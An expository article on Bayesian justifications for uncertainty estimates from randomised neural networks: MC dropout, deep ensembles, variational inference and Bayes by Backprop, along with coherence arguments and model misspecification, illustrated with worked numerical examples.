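# Bayesian interpretations of randomised neural networks: dropout, ensembles, variational inference and adversarial weight uncertainty

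## Networks with random parts, and Bayes' rule applied to weights

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The full set of weights, written $w$, contains a few dozen numbers in a toy network and billions in a large one. The weights usually stay fixed after training, and the same input always produces the same output. Some networks contain deliberate randomness, so one input produces a range of outputs. Researchers often treat the width of that range as a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. They usually justify this with Bayesian statistics, in which probabilities represent degrees of belief and are updated from data by Bayes' rule. How well this justification holds depends on the procedure.

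### What training minimises

Training means adjusting the weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. Take a network that predicts a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, and write $f(x,w)$ for its output on input $x$. The usual loss here is the squared error, summed over the training examples. Now suppose that each observed value $y$ equals the network's output plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability density of that value is then proportional to $\exp(-(y-f(x,w))^2/2\sigma^2)$. Multiplying these terms over all the examples gives the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed data $D$. Minus the logarithm of the likelihood is

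$$-\log p(D\mid w)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i-f(x_i,w)\big)^2+\text{constant},$$

so the weights with the smallest squared error are also the weights with the highest likelihood.

A network that sorts inputs into classes needs no separate assumption about noise, because it already outputs a probability for every class. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class, summed over the examples, which is exactly the negative log likelihood. An example adds 0.22 to the loss if the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1.

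Many training recipes penalise large weights by adding a weight decay term, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$. Up to a constant, this too is minus the logarithm of a probability density, in which each weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$. MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* sets out the correspondence term by term. The data error corresponds to the likelihood, and the penalty to a prior, a probability distribution over the weights fixed before seeing the data. Minimising the sum of the two terms maximises the likelihood times the prior, which gives the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable setting of the weights given the data and the prior.

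In practice the match is looser. Training usually stops at a good setting of the weights, which may not be the best one. Much software also averages the data loss over the examples instead of summing it. A fixed decay coefficient then corresponds to a prior that gets narrower as the dataset grows, even though a prior is supposed to be settled before the data arrive.

### From one setting of the weights to all of them

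Bayes' rule itself does not single out any setting. It gives a distribution over all of them, the posterior:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

To predict the outcome $y$ for a new input $x$, a Bayesian averages the predictions of every possible network, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The average is the posterior predictive distribution:

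$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

The posterior predictive probability can differ a great deal from the MAP network's prediction. Suppose only three settings of the weights are possible, with posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat, and the other two give it 10%. The MAP network uses the first setting, so it predicts 90%, while the posterior predictive probability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42%.

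The integral is hard to compute for real networks. It has an exact formula for a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, but not for a network, where the weights of one layer pass through the nonlinear functions of the next. Trying only ten values for each weight is also infeasible, because it takes $10^d$ evaluations for a network with $d$ weights, and the smallest network tested in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) has about four million weights. Drawing weights at random from the prior helps little, since almost every draw fits the data badly and contributes very little to the average.

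The idea appealed to people well before they could carry it out. Gal (2016), in the thesis chapter *The Language of Uncertainty*, traces the prior over weights to a 1987 paper by Denker and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and the first recognisable Bayesian neural network to Tishby, Levin and Solla in 1989. The two works usually cited as the origin came a little later and handle the integral differently.

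MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, approximated the posterior locally with a normal distribution centred on the MAP estimate and matched to the posterior's curvature there. This gives error bars on the weights and outputs, and an estimate of $p(D)$, which MacKay called the evidence and used to compare networks. In the conference paper, MacKay plotted a hundred or so networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. The evidence tracked the error on new data very closely, even though the networks that fitted the training data best did not do best on new data. The correlation became much poorer when MacKay forced all the weights to decay at a single rate, because this was a badly chosen prior.

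Neal objected to the normal approximation because a network's posterior can have many separate peaks. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* (Neal, 1993) draws samples from the posterior instead. The method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats minus the log posterior as the height of a landscape and simulates a particle moving over it with random kicks, arranged so that in the long run the particle spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is still the closest available method to exact inference. Neal tried it on a simulated robot arm, using a network with 16 hidden units and 200 training cases. One run needed 500,000 passes over the training data and took about four hours on a computer of the time. The average of 250 sampled networks had a slightly lower test error than anything Neal got from conventional training, and the networks' predictions varied more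 for inputs outside the region the training data covered.

People who interpret the spread of a network's predictions as uncertainty hope to see that widening away from the data, but it depends on the prior. In his thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal (1994, cited by later writers as Neal 1995) conceded that a prior over weights "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". People don't have prior beliefs about individual weights. Neal therefore studied what kinds of function a given prior favours as the network grows without limit. For some priors, the limit is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal.

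### Two kinds of uncertainty in one prediction

A posterior predictive distribution can be spread out because the outcome is noisy, so that even knowing the right weights would not be enough to predict it with certainty. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The distribution can also be spread out because the data fit several settings of the weights that give different predictions. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it.

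The standard way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is: $H[p]=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which comes to one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. The entropy of the posterior predictive distribution splits exactly into two terms:

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y\mid x,D)\big]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid D)}\,H\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I\big[y;w\mid x,D\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

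The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the predicted outcome and the weights, which is how much learning either one would reduce uncertainty about the other. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) equivalently writes the epistemic term as the average KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) from each network's prediction to the overall average, which is zero when all the networks agree.

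Three networks and three classes (cat, dog and fox) are enough to see it work. Give each network equal posterior weight.

| Predictions of the three networks (cat, dog, fox) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three: (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.92 bits | 0.92 | 0 |
| All three: (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.58 bits | 1.58 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 1.58 bits | 0.92 | 0.66 |

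The second and third rows have the same average prediction, one third for each animal, so the average alone can't distinguish them. In the second row, every network assigns about the same probability to each animal. In the third, each network assigns a fairly high probability to one animal, but the animal differs between networks, so a label for this picture would help to decide between them.

Choosing what to label next was an early use of the formula in machine learning. Houlsby and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed querying the input for which the predictions of plausible weights differ most. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the epistemic term back to Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments. They argue that, with a finite dataset, the term only estimates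 how much the entropy would fall with unlimited data, and that the estimate can be far off.

The phrase "more data can reduce it" also needs qualifying, because the data must be of the right kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. All the training examples come from one site, where the labels are fair coin flips. At a second site, every label equals a hidden bit, about which the first site carries no information. A Bayesian therefore has one bit of uncertainty about a label at the second site, and the formula classes all of it as epistemic. A million more examples from the first site would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single example from the second would remove it. This matters most for out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike anything in the training data, because more of the same data may never include anything like them.

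Other complaints concern the measure itself. Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information is not largest under complete ignorance, as summarised in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026). With two classes, if every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the epistemic term is about 0.28 bits. If the only candidates are "certainly yes" and "certainly no", at even odds, it is a full bit. Whether this is a defect depends on what the measure is for. It does measure disagreement, which is greater in the second case. Gillis and Trappenberg add in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) that the split between epistemic uncertainty and noise is a modelling convention. The same variation can count as noise for a model given only a patient's age and as learnable for one also given a blood test.

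Christensen and colleagues show that the epistemic term can never exceed the logarithm of the number of networks or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. If the three networks above were each completely certain of some animal, the epistemic term could only be 0, 0.92 or 1.58 bits. When all the networks are nearly certain of the same class, the epistemic term must be smaller than the aleatoric one. In their experiments on small photographs and handwritten digits, the epistemic share of the total fell as network size increased, to about 20% for the largest networks, which had 41 million weights. The larger networks were also more accurate and better at detecting classes held back from training. The aleatoric term was often better than the epistemic term at detecting those unfamiliar classes, although the names suggest the opposite. A low epistemic figure from a few large, confident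 networks is therefore weak evidence that the training data are sufficient to determine the answer.

### Where the randomness comes from

In practice, the networks in the formula come from one of three sources. The first is dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed keeping dropout on at prediction time and estimating uncertainty from repeated passes, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout. The second is a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It consists of several copies of one network, trained separately from different random starting weights. The third is a network with random weights. In the method Blundell and colleagues published in 2015, the network learns a mean and a width for each weight's distribution during training, and each prediction uses newly drawn weights. A more recent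 method, from Schweighofer and colleagues, deliberately searches for weights that fit the training data about as well as a given network but contradict its prediction on the input in question.

The entropy formula can be applied to the outputs of any of these networks, because it needs only a list of predictions, whether or not the networks behind them are draws from a posterior. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that active learning uses the same term without any Bayesian commitments, under the name "query by committee". It is an open question when the spread of such a network's outputs may be read as rational uncertainty.

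The spread of exact posterior draws follows from the prior, the likelihood and the data by the rules of probability. Anyone who accepts the prior and the likelihood must therefore accept exactly that much uncertainty, though one can still dispute the prior. Dropout, ensembles and learned weight noise do not produce exact posterior draws. Their defenders call them approximately Bayesian, but people have meant several different things by that.

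## What it can mean to call a procedure approximately Bayesian

A person who calls a procedure approximately Bayesian may be making any of four claims:

1. The divergence claim: from a stated family of distributions, the procedure picks the one with the smallest stated divergence to a stated posterior.
2. The prediction claim: the procedure's predictions are close to the posterior predictive distribution, whatever its derivation.
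3. The limit claim: the procedure's output converges to the posterior as something grows without bound, such as computing time, the number of samples or the width of the network.
4. The as-if claim: some prior and some likelihood exist under which the procedure's output is a posterior.

Some of the quarrel over dropout and ensembles comes from people defending one of these claims while their critics attack another.

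### How the claims come apart

Variational inference satisfies the divergence claim by construction. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) emphasises that it gives the optimal approximation of the exact posterior within a fixed family. But the best member of a poor family can still predict badly. Suppose a model has two weights and its prediction for some input is their sum. The data determine the difference between the weights well and the sum badly, so in the posterior each weight has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The sum then has a standard deviation of about 2. A mean-field Gaussian treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent the correlation. The mean-field Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence to this posterior gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.2, a tenth of the correct value.

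The family can be narrower still. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis et al., 2021) also treats the MAP estimate as variational inference, using distributions that put all their probability on a single setting of the weights. The MAP estimate is the best of these if one ignores an infinite constant, so it satisfies the divergence claim even though it expresses no epistemic uncertainty.

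The prediction claim can hold for a procedure that has no posterior. In the earlier example of three possible networks and a photograph, the posterior predictive probability of a cat was 42%. One ordinary network that outputs 42% for that photograph matches this prediction. But its epistemic term is zero, while the exact posterior's is 0.51 bits, so satisfying the prediction claim does not guarantee the correct epistemic uncertainty.

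Hamiltonian Monte Carlo satisfies the limit claim under suitable conditions, but a real run is finite. Suppose a posterior has two equally probable peaks. Networks in one give the photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat, and networks in the other give it 10%, so the correct posterior prediction is 50%. A sampler that crosses between the peaks once in a million steps will eventually converge to 50%. After a thousand steps, though, its average will almost certainly still be 90% or 10%, and its samples will show no disagreement. Averaging two separately trained networks that happened to land in different peaks would give 50% immediately, but there is no general guarantee that training more copies would converge to the posterior.

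### Whether some prior can always be found

For a single dataset, the as-if claim is trivial, because any distribution over the weights is the posterior if it is also the prior and the likelihood is the same for all weights.

Requiring one prior and one likelihood, fixed in advance for every possible dataset, is an obvious repair but still a surprisingly weak condition. Suppose a forecaster of coin tosses starts at 50% and then always gives 90% to whichever side came up last. The forecaster's probability for heads, heads, tails is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045. Multiplying in this way gives every sequence a probability, and the probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to one. Conditioning on the tosses so far returns exactly the forecaster's next prediction, so the forecaster is a perfect Bayesian, with a model in which each toss tends to copy the one before.

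Calling a procedure approximately Bayesian has real content only if somebody accepts the likelihood. The usual training loss treats the examples as independent given the weights, so their order can't affect the posterior. Suppose a forecaster predicts tails after heads-tails and heads after tails-heads. Its predictions depend on the order of the flips, so no prior over the coin's bias can reproduce them if the flips are treated as independent given that bias.

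Le Folgoc and colleagues reinterpret dropout as a change of model, in which the prior switches each weight on or off at random. Even under the changed model, dropout does not give the posterior, because it draws the switches from the prior regardless of the data. It is a worse approximation to the posterior of the original model. In a regression with ten weights and a known exact posterior, the KL divergence from that posterior to dropout's distribution was infinite, because dropout puts all its probability on 1,024 separate points. The corresponding divergence for a mean-field Gaussian was 3.2.

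A theorem that began with Abraham Wald seems to make as-if status more of an achievement. A procedure's risk is its expected loss in each state of the world, and a procedure is admissible if no rival has risk at least as low in every state and lower in some. Duanmu and Roy (2016) set out the theorem in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. With finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible procedure is Bayes for some prior, meaning it minimises expected loss under that prior. Conversely, every procedure that is Bayes for a prior giving all states some probability is admissible.

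So every admissible procedure is Bayes for some prior, though that prior may be unreasonable. Suppose a coin's bias towards heads is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the loss is squared error. The procedure that always answers 0.9, whatever the data, is admissible because every other procedure has a larger expected loss when the bias is 0.9. It is Bayes for a prior that is certain of 0.9. The theorem is also weaker outside the finite case. With continuous parameters, an admissible procedure need not be Bayes, and a limit of Bayes procedures can be neither Bayes nor admissible.

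### What the arguments for conditioning offer an approximation

Two other arguments support conditioning, the practice of updating by Bayes' rule. One is about bets and goes back to Bruno de Finetti. In the version described in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015), a person names a price for a promise that pays 1 if some proposition is true, and an opponent chooses whether to buy or sell the promise at that price. If the prices break the rules of probability, the opponent can assemble a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes the opponent a profit whatever happens.

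Neural networks usually pass this test at any one moment, since their class probabilities add up to one by design. Approximate inference goes wrong in the step from prior to posterior, so the relevant version of the argument is the one about updating, usually credited to David Lewis. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) gives a worked example. An agent gives B a probability of 0.8 and "A and B" a probability of 0.4. After learning B, the agent should give A a probability of 0.5, but plans to give it 0.4. A bookmaker sells the agent two bets. The first costs $0.40 and pays $1 if A and B are both true. The second costs $0.08 and pays $0.40 if B is false. If B is false, the agent has paid $0.48 and gets $0.40 back, a loss of $0.08. If B is true, the bookmaker buys from the agent, for $0.40, a bet that pays $1 if A is true. This cancels the first bet, and the agent again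 loses $0.08.

The loss is 0.8 × 0.1, the probability of B times the error in the planned update. A bookmaker could run the scheme for every possible dataset at once, and the sure loss would then be the average error, weighted by the prior probability of each dataset. An approximation with small errors therefore loses little. Because the loss depends on the error in the predictions, the argument gives graded support to the prediction claim and no direct support to the other three. But a method could be badly wrong on the dataset researchers actually have and still lose almost nothing, if the prior made that dataset improbable.

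The bookmaker has to know the agent's plan, and De Bona and Staffel note that an agent who plans to condition but fails to do so is immune. People who use a published approximation can't rely much on this exception, at least where the approximation's errors are predictable.

The other argument, Cox's theorem, starts from requirements on reasoning. In the physicist E. T. Jaynes's version, degrees of plausibility are real numbers, they vary in a common-sense way with the facts, and the order of considering the evidence makes no difference. The conclusion is that any system meeting these requirements is conditional probability, up to a change of scale. However, Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011) shows that the result fails in finite domains, even under assumptions stronger than Cox's. Terenin and Draper report that most correct proofs exclude a case as simple as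 rolling two dice, and they add an axiom about repeated events to cover it. Even a flawless proof would offer little here, because the theorem covers only systems that meet the axioms exactly and leaves open whether nearly meeting them makes a system nearly probabilistic.

Wald's approach adapts better to approximation. Duanmu and Roy call a procedure ε-Bayes if its average loss under some prior is within ε of the lowest achievable. No other procedure can then have a loss more than ε lower in every state, because its average loss would also be more than ε lower. This guarantee depends only on losses, so a procedure can have it even if its distribution over weights looks nothing like the posterior.

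### Degrees of incoherence

Philosophers have asked more generally why anyone who can't be perfectly coherent should care about being nearly so. According to Jackson's summary in *Settling the Unsettled*, Julia Staffel argues in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* that rationality is more like learning a language than landing a dream job, because getting part of the way brings part of the benefit.

Making this precise requires a measure of distance from coherence. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes needed, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5 is 0.1 away from the nearest coherent beliefs. A bookmaker can sell this person a bet on each outcome, each paying $1 if it wins, for a total of $1.10. Exactly one bet will win, so the buyer is sure to lose $0.10. De Bona and Staffel report that, with stakes of at most 1, the largest sure loss always equals this distance.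 Their result for accuracy is weaker. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) shows that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, though other ways may not.

De Bona and Staffel's extension to updating is closest to the case of a network. Two people, Jane and Clara, start with the same slightly incoherent beliefs, in which "A and B" and "B without A" are equally probable. If they learn B, Jane plans to give A a probability of 0.5, and Clara plans to give it 0.3. Both will then be coherent, but Clara's plan fits her starting beliefs worse. De Bona and Staffel measure the extra sure loss that a plan introduces, and recommend plans that keep it as small as possible. Applied to approximate inference, this means judging a method by how its output relates to the stated prior and data, not only by whether the output is a coherent distribution.

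Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that such rankings can depend on chance. He describes two agents with incoherent beliefs about a coin's bias. At first the second agent is closer to coherence, because the first agent's beliefs add up to infinity. Both then toss the coin and multiply their prior by the likelihood. If it lands heads, the first agent becomes perfectly coherent and the second does not. If it lands tails, the second agent is still closer. The example does not transfer directly to neural networks, because it requires that the agents not rescale their beliefs to add up to one, as they would in ordinary Bayesian practice. A milder worry probably does transfer, that a method that comes closer to the posterior on one dataset may not do so on the next.

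Staffel's theory is also meant for judging beliefs from the outside. It does not tell an imperfect reasoner what to do next, which Jackson finds disappointing. The same limitation matters to someone choosing between inference methods on a fixed budget.

### Wilson's spectrum

Andrew Gordon Wilson's argument about how to classify methods centres on closeness to the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov (2021) set it out in full in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They object to the habit of presenting deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian rival to Bayesian methods and citing the ensembles' better results as a reason to give up on Bayesian methods.

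The argument starts from the premise that every inference method in deep learning is approximate, which is right for networks of practical size. One might still reserve the word "Bayesian" for methods that satisfy the limit claim. Wilson and Izmailov reply that this would exclude most variational methods and MacKay's normal approximation, because drawing more samples from an approximate posterior never turns it into the exact one. Sampling methods can be guaranteed to converge to the exact posterior, but in deep learning people use versions that may be biased, and stop after a handful of samples. The reply seems fair, because a guarantee about the limit is little help to someone who stops long before reaching it.

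From there, Wilson and Izmailov infer that methods lie on a spectrum according to how closely they represent the Bayesian ideal. The premise alone doesn't support this, because the fact that nobody can work out an exact answer doesn't make every guess an approximation to it. A reviewer of *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (NeurIPS, 2020), the conference paper behind much of the argument, similarly objected that there are many ways to average models and that calling them all Bayesian isn't useful. The reviewer preferred to keep the term for averages over something that can naturally be interpreted as an approximate posterior. Wilson and Izmailov can answer that ensembles qualify because of their measured closeness to the Bayesian ideal, which is an empirical matter.

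Suppose method A, which its inventors introduced as non-Bayesian, comes closer to the posterior predictive distribution than method B, which is labelled Bayesian. If A then outperforms B, that doesn't seem to be evidence against Bayesian averaging. Wilson and Izmailov go further and say the lesson is "the exact opposite", that A's success is evidence for Bayesian methods. This holds only if A does better because it is closer to the posterior predictive distribution. They also cite work in which ensembles generalise better than exact Bayesian averaging when the test inputs come from a somewhat different distribution than the training inputs, and closeness can't explain the ensembles' advantage in those cases.

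A spectrum also needs a measure of distance, and different measures can rank the same methods differently. Suppose the exact posterior predictive probability of a rare disease is 1%, one method gives 0% and another gives 5%. The first is closer by absolute difference, but the KL divergence from the exact prediction to the first is infinite, while to the second it is only 0.025 nats. Wilson and Izmailov's toy regression used the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why they had chosen it and whether other measures gave the same picture. Another reviewer questioned the use of their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs as the exact answer. Those runs started from conventionally trained networks, much as an ensemble does, so one might expect the two to look alike.

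One reply is that the choice of measure should depend on what the method is used for. Staffel takes this approach to the same problem. She considers several distances between sets of beliefs, and includes the absolute distance because it tracks betting losses. A doctor for whom it would be disastrous to assign zero probability to a real possibility has reason to prefer KL divergence. Another reply is that the choice won't matter if one method is closer by every measure anyone has reason to use. Both replies seem sound, but they leave a separate ranking of methods for each purpose, and no agreed order for some pairs.

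Making a procedure more closely Bayesian also takes resources. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that agents with limited resources often have to give up accuracy to gain coherence. One of its examples is a car buyer who compares prices first but ignores differences under $1,000 and decides those cases by safety. The buyer can end up preferring the first car to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, yet may still choose better than someone who always takes the cheapest. The NeurIPS reviewers raised a similar issue in machine learning when they asked whether the extra computation would be better used to train one larger network.

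### When the model is wrong

Whether the exact posterior is a good ideal depends on the likelihood. A model is misspecified if no setting of its weights matches the process that generated the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews this case. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the setting whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the true process, and its width no longer reflects how much the estimate would vary between datasets.

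For example, someone might estimate an average from 100 measurements, assuming that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 3. With a flat prior, the posterior for the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the estimate really varies by 0.3 from sample to sample, so the 95% interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time. With 10,000 measurements, both standard deviations are ten times smaller and the coverage is still 49%. In a model with a fixed number of parameters, more data usually reduces the effect of a poor prior, but generally not the effect of a wrong likelihood.

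The posterior can also become certain when no single parameter setting fits the data well. Suppose half the outcomes lie near −3 and half near +3, and the model is one normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on a mean of 0, where there are almost no outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty in the technical sense goes to zero while the predictions stay bad, and approximating this posterior more closely would only bring a method's predictions closer to those bad ones.

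Some statisticians have therefore proposed a different target. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) weights each setting according to the share of the data it describes best, so in this example both −3 and +3 would keep substantial weight. This posterior collapses to a single point only if the model is well specified. In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie and Sharrock (2026) write that under misspecification the standard posterior "ceases to be the natural object of interest", and that the alternative predicts better under some regularity conditions. In such a case, an ensemble that kept its members spread out would be further from the exact posterior but might well be more useful.

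Bayes' rule keeps one justification that doesn't require a true model. Jewson presents the posterior as the solution of an optimisation problem over all distributions $q$ on the weights:

$$p(w\mid D)=\arg\min_q\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[-\log p(D\mid w)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term rewards fitting the data and the second rewards staying near the prior. Anyone who accepts this trade-off has a reason to use the posterior, whether or not the model is true. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the posterior's spread is meaningful. Multiplying the first term by a constant η still gives a well-defined distribution, which is wider if η is below 1. In the example with the noisy measurements, η = 1/9 would restore the right width, but in models with many parameters a single constant generally can't correct the width for every parameter. One can also replace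 the log likelihood with another loss, which makes the as-if claim even easier to satisfy because it no longer requires a likelihood.

When the objective uses the log likelihood and η equals 1, the exact posterior minimises it over all distributions. Variational inference minimises the same objective over a family of distributions small enough to search.

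## Variational inference: fitting a distribution to the posterior over weights

A mean-field Gaussian has one mean and one standard deviation per weight, and variational inference adjusts them all to bring the distribution as close as possible to the posterior. A few lines of algebra show how to minimise the distance between the two even though nobody can compute the posterior.

### The evidence lower bound

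Write $q(w)$ for the candidate distribution. Its KL divergence to the posterior is the average log ratio of the two densities, over weights drawn from $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log q(w)-\log p(w\mid D)\big].$$

By Bayes' rule, $\log p(w\mid D)=\log p(D\mid w)+\log p(w)-\log p(D)$. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big).$$

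The left side is the logarithm of what MacKay called the evidence, and it is the same for every $q$. Any change to $q$ that raises the evidence lower bound therefore reduces the KL divergence to the posterior by the same amount. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, the bound never exceeds $\log p(D)$. An optimiser can estimate the bound by drawing weights from $q$, without computing $p(D)$.

In the earlier example, three settings of the weights have posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If $q$ puts all its probability on the first setting, the bound falls short of $\log p(D)$ by $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Splitting the probability evenly between the first two settings reduces the shortfall to 0.37 nats.

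Because the average is over draws from $q$, the penalty is large if $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but leaving out part of the posterior adds little. If the posterior has two equal peaks, far apart, and $q$ fits one perfectly but misses the other, the penalty is only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Variational inference therefore tends to fit a single peak and understate the uncertainty.

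If the prior on each weight is a standard normal distribution, the KL term for a mean-field Gaussian is a sum over the weights of $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$. The $\mu^2$ part is ordinary weight decay. The $-\log\sigma^2$ part comes from the entropy of $q$ and stops the noise from shrinking to zero. Some methods keep this part and drop the prior.

### Noisy weights as a shorter message

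In 1993, Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, reached the same kind of objective by asking how to prevent overfitting. They argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the training outputs. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the outputs. The sender can transmit the weights of a trained network and then the network's errors. More precise weights reduce the number of bits needed to send the errors, but take more bits themselves. Adding noise to a weight reduces the bits needed to send it, and training can adjust the noise level to find the best trade-off.

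With bits-back coding, the net number of bits needed to send a noisy weight equals the KL term. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the method to work by Wallace in 1990. The sender uses the bits of some unrelated message to pick a value of the weight from $q$, then transmits that value in a code based on the prior. After recovering the outputs, the receiver can repeat the training, obtain $q$ and work out which bits picked the value. Sending the value takes $-\log p(w)$ bits, but the receiver also recovers $-\log q(w)$ bits of the unrelated message, so the net length is on average $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. With a standard normal prior and a mean of zero, the net length is zero for a weight with a standard deviation of 1, 2.6 bits at 0.1 and 5.9 bits at 0.01.

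On this reading, the prior is a code that the two parties have agreed on, so it doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs. Noise is added to the weights because sending them more precisely takes more bits. This is a good reason to add noise, but it doesn't show that the amount of noise matches how uncertain we should be about the weights.

### Bayes by Backprop

The early methods worked only for a few simple kinds of network. In 2011, Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, introduced a version based on random sampling that people could apply to most of them. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, then showed how to make the gradients in this approach unbiased, and how to use priors that aren't normal. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, stores a mean $\mu$ and a second number $\rho$ for each weight. The standard deviation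 is $\sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$, which is always positive. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution for every weight.
2. Set each weight to $w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute $\log q(w)-\log p(w)-\log p(D\mid w)$, a one-draw estimate of minus the evidence lower bound.
4. Use backpropagation, the standard way to find how a loss changes with each weight, to get the gradient with respect to $w$.
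5. Convert this into gradients for $\mu$ and $\rho$ by the chain rule, and take a small step downhill in both.

The conversion is easy because all the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, which doesn't depend on $\mu$ or $\sigma$. Suppose a weight has $\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.2$, and the draw is $\varepsilon=1.5$, so $w=0.8$. If the data loss rises by 2 per unit of $w$, it rises by 2 per unit of $\mu$ and by 2 × 1.5 = 3 per unit of $\sigma$, so a gradient descent step on the data loss for this draw lowers both $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

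Averaged over many draws, the data term pushes $\sigma$ down in proportion to the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises on either side of the current weight, while the entropy term pushes $\sigma$ up. With a normal prior of variance $1/\alpha$ and an average curvature of $c$, the two balance at $\sigma^2=1/(c+\alpha)$. If $\alpha=1$, a weight that doesn't affect the fit keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1, and a weight with a curvature of 99 ends up with a standard deviation of 0.1.

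Blundell and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their networks had two hidden layers, and the test errors were:

| Training method | 400 units per layer | 800 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, normal prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

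The mixture prior combines a broad normal distribution with a very narrow one around zero. The method did about as well as dropout with this prior, but each step took roughly twice the computation. With the plain normal prior, it did no better than ordinary training, and got worse as the network grew. Blundell and colleagues also chose the mixture's settings by checking performance on held-out digits, so the prior was not strictly fixed before seeing the data. Much of the learned noise was on weights that hardly mattered. In a network with 2.4 million weights, deleting the 95% with the smallest means relative to their standard deviations raised the error only from 1.24% to 1.29%.

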